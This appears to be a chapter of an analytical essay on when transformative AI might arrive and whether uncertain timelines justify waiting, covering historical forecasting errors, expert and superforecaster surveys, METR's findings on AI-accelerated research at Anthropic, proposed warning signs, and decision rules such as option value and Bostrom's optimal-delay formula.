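Whether AI is a more urgent danger than climate change depends partly on how soon AI could cause a catastrophe. Experts have often been badly wrong about when new technologies would arrive, expecting some too early and others too late.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Stuart Russell's favourite example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". The next day, after reading about the speech in a newspaper, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

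Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, and if some element released two whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going.

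Szilard did not know which element would do this and spent years testing the wrong ones. He had almost given up when Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. On 3 March 1939 Szilard found that splitting uranium released neutrons, and he went home with "very little doubt in my mind that the world was headed for grief". He tried to keep such results secret, with limited success. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

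Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, used this history to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought any danger from AI was centuries away. Russell pointed out that only hours separated Rutherford's dismissal from the idea that refuted it. But the bomb itself took nearly twelve years, and would have taken longer if Hahn had not come across fission while looking for something else.

The example shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is possible in his own field, and that events can quickly prove him wrong. It gives no reason to think that some other dismissed technology is about to arrive. Russell wanted only to show that the chance of disaster was more than infinitesimal, and he admitted that people had made many unconvincing arguments for it.

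### Predictions that came too early

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, is the usual example of the opposite mistake. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it as a source of energy within two decades. An American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel for the first time in December 2022, and fusion still does not supply electricity. It has taken more than seventy years so far, while fission took a few years to master, even though both looked promising to physicists who understood them well.

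AI researchers have often been too optimistic as well. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, and I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In *Which AI Risks Matter*, Campanella (2024) calls overconfident predictions about AI "as old as the field itself" but still takes the risks seriously.

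Anyone can support either conclusion by choosing examples that fit it. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies and ten of them work within fifteen years. A writer could tell ten stories as striking as Rutherford's, even though the experts were right 99 per cent of the time. Nobody has a complete list of past dismissals and predictions, so nobody knows how often each kind of mistake happens.

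The same problem affects attempts to score recent predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" public predictions. By 4 September the site had settled five of them. It judged that only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

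Seven weeks later, Todd (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different predictions. The earlier one concerned widely publicized predictions, which tend to be bold, and bold predictions often fail. Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts of test scores and company revenue, over eighteen months in which both rose unusually fast.

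### What forecasters now expect

Forecasters rarely try to predict when AI will become dangerous, because people disagree about what counts as dangerous. Most instead predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each group defines differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a system on sale to the public that outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The panellists had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such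 a system existed, which might be some time after it appeared.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 answered in late 2023. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its "first general AI system" must be a single system that can pass a long conversation test against expert judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, write computer programs and assemble a complicated model car. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025.

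| Forecasters | Date | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
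| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes all four tests | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

These dates are very uncertain. The panel's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, they put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The date by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving is therefore somewhat later than the usually quoted 2050.

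Individual forecasters are often just as unsure. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom people usually think of as expecting very early dates. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His central date was 2030, and he gave about a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

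### How the question changes the answer

The largest gap in the table is between two answers from the same survey. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too, yet the researchers expected this to happen 69 years later. Some may have thought of laws and customs that would protect human jobs, although the question was about what machines could do. Others may have imagined a whole job more vividly than a list of tasks. The researchers' opinions also seem unsettled, because they tend to give later dates when AI Impacts asks how likely AI is by a certain year than when it asks for the year by which AI is, say, 50 per cent likely.

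Under an easier definition of AGI, some researchers think it has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. But 52.4 per cent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The survey was small, so the exact percentages matter less than how much earlier many of these researchers placed AGI than the panel's date of 2050.

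A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel's wording, arguing that its baseline scenario for AI progress was already more ambitious than several outside forecasts. Panellists might have described slower progress if they had not been given that scenario.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on exactly when they entered. The term "AGI" is therefore useful for planning far ahead but much less useful near the boundary, where AI may be now. Ord prefers to ask when transformative AI will arrive.

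### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did a decade ago. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who pointed out that even "long" timelines have become short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away, while those with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Now many people who defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. The panel's experts are more cautious, but their forecast would not have seemed especially cautious in 2015.

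Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts, finds that all of them brought their dates forward, and judges none of them especially reliable. Their agreement that AGI will come sooner than they had expected is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups watch the same AI systems and read each other's forecasts.

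Company leaders have changed their minds quickly too. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away but now expects it in 2028 or 2029. He has acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to treat everything he says about it as a pure forecast.

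Predictions that people can check are the best evidence that forecasters have been too cautious. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow panellists, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers told AI Impacts when they expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their central answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof.

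The panel made a similar mistake about software. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd thinks he misjudged test scores partly because he expected them to rise by equal steps. A score that starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months reaches only 4 per cent after the first six months, which looks like almost no progress. Two years later it has reached 64 per cent.

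Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects better than its test scores. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have little visible effect on overall employment or economic output by now, and they have been right. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. The record therefore shows faster recent growth than most people expected in AI's measured abilities, but not in its effects on the world.

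### The revisions of November 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model to calculate when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model starts with how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, a gain of 1 times their original speed, and that this gain would double every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to 20 times the original speed, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

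The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But Kokotajlo treated a 4 per cent increase in programmers' speed as roughly the lowest plausible figure. From there, the extra speed would have to double almost nine times, which would take until spring 2030.

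On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

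Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward the AI Futures Project's dates. They took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

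Most of the forecasting methods pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them extend recent trends and several rely on information from the same company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress slows, the forecasts will all be wrong.

Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removals as a way to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. He adds that METR found AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to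 training models.

One published figure is a reason to be cautious about extending the trends. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress had only about doubled. Either the staff were exaggerating, or much of the work is waiting for experiments to finish, which would fit Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism".

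Some people who worry that dangerous AI could arrive soon think the new forecasts go too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid progress. One report moved Lifland's central date from about 2030 to 2027, which suggests his estimate was never very precise, and later evidence could move it back.

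### Would there be a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect to agree in time that dangerous AI is approaching. He based the argument on a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors sat in the room and ignored it. A fire alarm helps because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish, even if they had already smelled smoke. Yudkowsky did not expect any event to do this for AI, and thought people would still be disagreeing about how close it was when it arrived.

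Even the people who build a technology may not know it is close. In 1939 Fermi thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and less than four years later he produced one.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed with people who wanted to prepare for dangerous AI without clear signs that it was coming. In a 2020 article, he proposed four warning signs, which he called "canaries" after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. He thought that if one appeared, people would have ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. AI systems have since made uneven progress toward all four.

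- **Holding a substantial conversation.** Etzioni complained that Amazon's Alexa could not work out what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy that was too large for a bag. Language models now discuss almost any subject at length, so this sign has clearly appeared.
- **Driving as well as a person.** Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the operator Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But they work only in chosen areas, so the sign has partly appeared.
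- **Doing a doctor's job.** In a 2025 study by Google researchers, an AI system interviewed actors playing patients by text and diagnosed them more accurately than family doctors did. No AI system yet does the whole of a doctor's job with real patients.
- **Formulating its own learning problems.** Etzioni meant that a machine would decide what it needed to learn and how. The AI Futures Project cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas were promising, on tasks with checkable answers. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so this sign has appeared only in part.

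Etzioni was right that useful signs would come before human-level AI, at least on demanding definitions of it. The public learned from ChatGPT in late 2022 that machines could hold a conversation, and four years later most forecasters still think AGI is in the future. But people did not agree on what the signs meant. Etzioni had written that passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass for a person, would mean that human-level AI had arrived. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Few observers concluded that human-level AI had arrived, and many decided that the test had been too easy.

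*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a blog post, points out that the milestones Etzioni chose as warning signs may not leave ample time, because they are hard to reach without something close to human-level AI. Easier milestones would come earlier, but more of them would be false alarms. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose choosing signs more systematically. Experts would list the milestones on the way to transformative AI, map which ones depend on which, and watch for those that would make many others possible. This is better than relying on one person's intuition, but the map would still rest on expert guesses.

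AI companies now set warning signs for themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* describes one that Anthropic uses: AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. Before reaching that point, Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached it.

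METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic now appears to have crossed it. METR's best estimate is that progress has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

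This supports Yudkowsky more than Etzioni. The sign was a number chosen in advance, and investigators with unusual access to the company still could not say for certain whether it had appeared. But a warning can evidently persuade many informed people, though not everyone whose cooperation matters. Many forecasters changed their dates within days because of the investigation. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive did not.

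### What range of dates is reasonable?

Nobody can justify predicting a single year. Ord thinks that because well-informed people continue to disagree, each of them should accept a wide range, and his own is 3 to 100 years. He suggests that averaging the forecasts of experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. Suppose one expert gives transformative AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2040, while another gives 4 and 20 per cent. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance at 32 per cent by the end of 2028 and 55 per cent by 2040. A very early arrival is then a substantial possibility, but there is still a 45 per cent chance that it comes after 2040.

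No one can reasonably rule out transformative AI in the next few years. The people who predict it have detailed reasons, and the optimists of 2025 were closer to the truth about measured abilities than the sceptics. It would be just as unreasonable to treat 2027 as settled, since the case for that date relies heavily on one year of progress at one company. Transformative AI might also not arrive until the second half of the century, because progress may depend on a breakthrough that nobody has made.

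Dangerous AI may also arrive before or after AGI. The models that completed AISI's simulated attacks fall short of the panel's definition of AGI, and criminals could use AI for attacks before AGI exists. Loss of control, by contrast, might come years after AGI or never. The date depends on people's decisions too. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if companies or governments agreed to do so, what they forecast for 2027 might not happen that year, even if the forecast was a good one.

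## Does not knowing when justify waiting?

Transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a few years or not until the second half of the century. That uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether to wait until the danger is clearer, as some people propose, or whether waiting is the greater risk, as others think. The answer also depends on how long preparations take, what they cost and whether people could undo a mistake.

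### The case for waiting

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, explained why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compares the problem with overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, crowding and pollution may be killing people in Mars colonies, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng used the comparison again at a conference that March. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng added that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", when he thought they should worry more about jobs.

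Ng claimed both that dangerous AI was very far away and that nobody yet knew how to do useful work on it. He had little evidence that it was so far away. In the same answer he admitted that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come, which is hard to reconcile with a wait of centuries. His doubt about useful work was more reasonable. He expected human-level AI to need very different algorithms from those of 2015, so safety methods designed for existing systems might not have worked on it.

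Laws have a similar problem. Karnofsky (2024) warns in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. A legislator writing detailed AI safety rules in 2015 would probably have been thinking of robots and self-driving cars, and might have overlooked language models entirely. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* says that existing laws may be adequate for the language models of 2025, but that later systems could require governments to rethink almost everything. Nobody knows what those systems will be like or when they will exist.

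Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Many of them die from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. This is an argument against slowing AI down, but not against safety research or planning, which can go on while AI develops.

### The alien message

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell answers people who want to wait with a story that grew out of the comparison he and three physicists had made in 2014. As TIME retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends an automatic reply saying it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

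The reply is absurd, so the story shows that a distant and uncertain date is a poor excuse for doing nothing. But in the story the aliens are certainly coming and only the date is uncertain, whereas people disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive at all and whether it would be dangerous if it did.

Suppose instead that experts thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the message was a hoax. Governments should presumably still investigate where it came from and make some plans, but reorganising the world economy would be much harder to justify. Superintelligence also differs from the aliens, who would come whatever people did, because people could choose not to build it. That would require rival companies and governments to cooperate.

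Ng's story is biased in the opposite direction. Its danger is centuries away and would develop slowly and visibly, so colonists on Mars could track their population and build more housing as it grew. If AI became dangerous that gradually, waiting would be much safer. Neither story can settle whether waiting is safe, because each has an answer built into it.

### Dafoe and Russell against Etzioni

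In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who later proposed the "canaries" for dangerous AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey asking 193 distinguished AI researchers when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen.

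Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these researchers were not worried. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, yet he was very worried. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticising, had asked about danger in a survey of the most cited researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

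Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. They also rejected his complaint that people who warn about AI forget its benefits, comparing it to accusing engineers who study nuclear meltdowns of forgetting that power stations produce electricity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. An answer of "more than 25 years" could mean 26 years or 500, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to start a 30-year project. The comparison with climate change is weaker, because climate change had a known remedy in 2016 and the risks of AI did not. Dafoe and Russell showed that a distant danger can deserve attention, but they did not answer Ng's doubt about whether early work would be useful.

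Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted a researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that claims about risk should rest on data, and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell". The researchers were right that superintelligence would not arrive within a decade of the survey, but that is little evidence about whether people should have spent the decade preparing.

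### A rule for acting early

A simple rule helps to show where people disagree. Acting now pays if

*p × q × r × L > C*

where

- *p* is the chance that dangerous AI arrives before preparations started later would be ready
- *q* is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe
- *r* is the share of that chance that early work would remove
- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens
- *C* is the extra cost of acting before more is known.

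Suppose *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1, *r* is 0.5 and *L* is 100. The expected gain from acting now is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. If *p*, the chance of early arrival, is only 0.02, the gain falls to 0.1. Early work is then worth a tenth as much, but it still has value.

If the unit is a trillion dollars, a loss of 100 is roughly the world's annual economic output. Early work would then be worth up to $1 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. A research programme costing $10 billion would be worthwhile in both cases, but a restriction that cost the economy $500 billion would be worthwhile only in the first. So people who disagree about timelines can still agree on cheap measures, though they will probably disagree about expensive ones.

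*C* includes only the extra cost of starting early, such as money spent on methods that turn out not to work. If a government would eventually have to train AI inspectors, most of the cost of training them is not part of *C*.

The value of *p* depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on when AI arrives. Suppose people wait for a clear warning, and it comes five years before dangerous AI does. A remedy that takes two years will be ready in time even if AI arrives quite soon, but one that takes ten years will be five years late even if AI is four decades away. A distant forecast alone therefore doesn't show that there is plenty of time.

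Some remedies are slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test. Karnofsky thinks it could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of AI's risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A known fault in a computer program, by contrast, may take an afternoon to fix, so many such fixes can safely wait until the systems exist.

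A very early arrival can also make slow remedies less useful. If dangerous AI arrives next year, a treaty that takes 20 years to negotiate won't help, even if talks begin today. In the rule, *p* would be high but *r* would be close to zero.

Nobody can measure *p*, *q* or *r* precisely. If one person's estimate of each is ten times another's, their estimates of the value of acting now will differ a thousandfold. The rule cannot settle that disagreement, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about. Ng thought both *p* and *r* were tiny. Russell's alien story makes *p* very high but gives no reason to think *r* is high. Evidence about forecasts would be relevant to *p*, while addressing Ng's doubt about *r* would require evidence that safety methods developed on today's systems still work on more advanced ones.

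### Keeping options open

The rule compares acting now with acting later, but some choices make it impossible to act later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this gives people a reason to avoid irreversible choices while they are still learning.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley that may contain a species found nowhere else. The dam would bring a net benefit of 10 if the species is absent and a net loss of 8 if it is present, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8, or 1, which is better than never building. However, a survey next year would reveal whether the species is there, and if the government waits for it, it will build only if the species is absent. Even if the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 9, or 4.5.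 Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

Releasing a dangerous AI model is irreversible, like flooding the valley, because nobody can retrieve every copy. Building a system that people cannot control would be an even clearer example of an irreversible step. Option value is therefore a reason to wait before building or releasing such systems. Ng wanted to wait before working on safety, but most safety work keeps options open. If a government trains inspectors and turns out not to need them, it loses some money but can give them other jobs.

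Opponents of early regulation can use the same reasoning. Laws and agencies are often hard to abolish, and Bostrom fears that a temporary ban on advanced AI could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Option value favours reversible measures, such as rules that expire after three years unless legislators renew them.

Climate economists faced a similar problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before its effects are certain. But closing a power station decades early wastes money that nobody can recover. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), Alan Manne and Richard Richels compared governments that learn before they act with governments that have to act first. They treated early emissions cuts as insurance, and the right amount depended on how likely serious harm was, how soon scientists would know, and how quickly the economy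 could change. Research that produced answers sooner or made clean energy cheaper could replace some of the early cuts.

For AI, this is an argument for hedging, or preparing for an outcome more than its probability alone would justify because being unprepared for it would do the most harm. It also shows why better tests of AI systems are so valuable. A government that expects reliable answers in two years can reasonably postpone an expensive decision until then, but it should not postpone the decision if the answers are twenty years away. The UN panel on AI warned that the answers may come too late.

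### Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made the more radical argument that very unlikely but extreme outcomes of climate change could matter more than all the others combined. Most analysts concentrated on the likeliest amounts of warming.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss. If the series never ends, the expected loss is infinite, even though each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before. If the losses stayed the same but their chances were 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, and so on, falling a hundredfold at each step, the expected loss would be only about 0.11. The expected loss therefore depends on how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size increases. When the chance falls slowly, statisticians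 say the distribution has a fat tail.

Weitzman thought climate forecasts had fat tails because scientists had too little evidence to rule out extreme warming. He also assumed that the harm from further losses grows without limit as people approach complete ruin. Under these assumptions, the expected loss from climate change was infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the second assumption would require people to give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, whereas people accept small risks of death when they cross roads and drive cars. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the expected loss becomes finite if there is any upper limit to how bad a catastrophe can be. Whether a fat tail then justifies stricter policy than a thin one depends on the actual numbers. Weitzman wanted governments to take extreme outcomes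 seriously and to admit how much their calculations depended on guesses about those outcomes, but he did not think they should spend everything they had on the climate.

His argument applies to AI in one important respect, because there is very little evidence about the worst outcomes, and a forecaster who considers only the most likely ones may leave out most of the risk. But the critics' objections apply too. If we count only people alive today, extinction would kill about eight billion, an enormous but finite loss. Precautions can also have extreme outcomes, such as the tyranny that Bostrom fears from worldwide enforcement, and anyone who argues from AI's worst outcomes has to consider these as well.

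### Preparing without slowing down

Preparing for more capable AI is different from slowing it down, though people often conflate the two when they argue about waiting. Preparing means studying the risks, testing systems, training inspectors, protecting models from theft and deciding who will do what in an emergency. Slowing down means developing or releasing more capable AI later than companies otherwise would. Preparation is relatively inexpensive and has little effect on AI's benefits. Slowing down postpones those benefits, so it needs a much stronger justification.

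Karnofsky suggests using if-then commitments to prepare before anyone fully understands the danger. AI companies have begun to make these commitments, promising to introduce certain safeguards if their models acquire a certain dangerous ability. Companies publish them early, find problems and revise them, much as they do with their products. A commitment requires little of a company until the ability appears, so the company does not have to predict when that will happen.

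Karnofsky admits that such commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics should focus less on that and more on how often companies revise the commitments and whether they resolve the questions left open. This is a good answer to the worry about regulating too early, because it treats early rules as drafts. But a company can also revise a promise because keeping it has become expensive, so an outside body would need to approve changes, or at least explain publicly whether each one improves safety.

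### Would delay make people safer?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asks when superintelligence should arrive to give humanity the best chance of survival. He guesses that if superintelligence had existed in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been 50 per cent, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about 1 percentage point. But delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

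Some of those dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids and climate change, persist from year to year. McAleese uses estimates by Toby Ord to put their combined existential risk at about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times smaller than the reduction in risk from a year of safety research. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks a delay of 1,000 years might be acceptable. But other new technologies are more dangerous. Ord's estimates imply about an 8 per cent chance that engineered pandemics and other human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe this century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese therefore thinks delay might either raise or lower the total risk.

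His own figures favour delay more strongly than he suggests. Spread evenly over a century, an 8 per cent risk is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the 1 point he assumes safety research gains each year. Delay would stop being worthwhile once the yearly gain from safety research fell below that yearly risk, or if a particularly dangerous technology were about to arrive. But the result depends heavily on the 1 point, which is a guess that would make alignment a 50-year project.

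Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion in his 2026 paper, partly because he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy if *x*, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97 per cent, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would be more than 40.

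That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom also allows people to wait for safety to improve, the basic idea is that they should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more of them than the year's ordinary deaths take away. He gives the best delay as

*t = (1/s) × ln[a(m + s) ÷ (m − n)]*

where *a* is the initial risk from AI, *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years. Both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the job and slow progress is hardly worth waiting for.

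The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and die at a constant rate, which means 2.5 per cent die each year. The current rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.8 per cent a year, because most people are still fairly young. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula lengthens the delay in the first example from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhere in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

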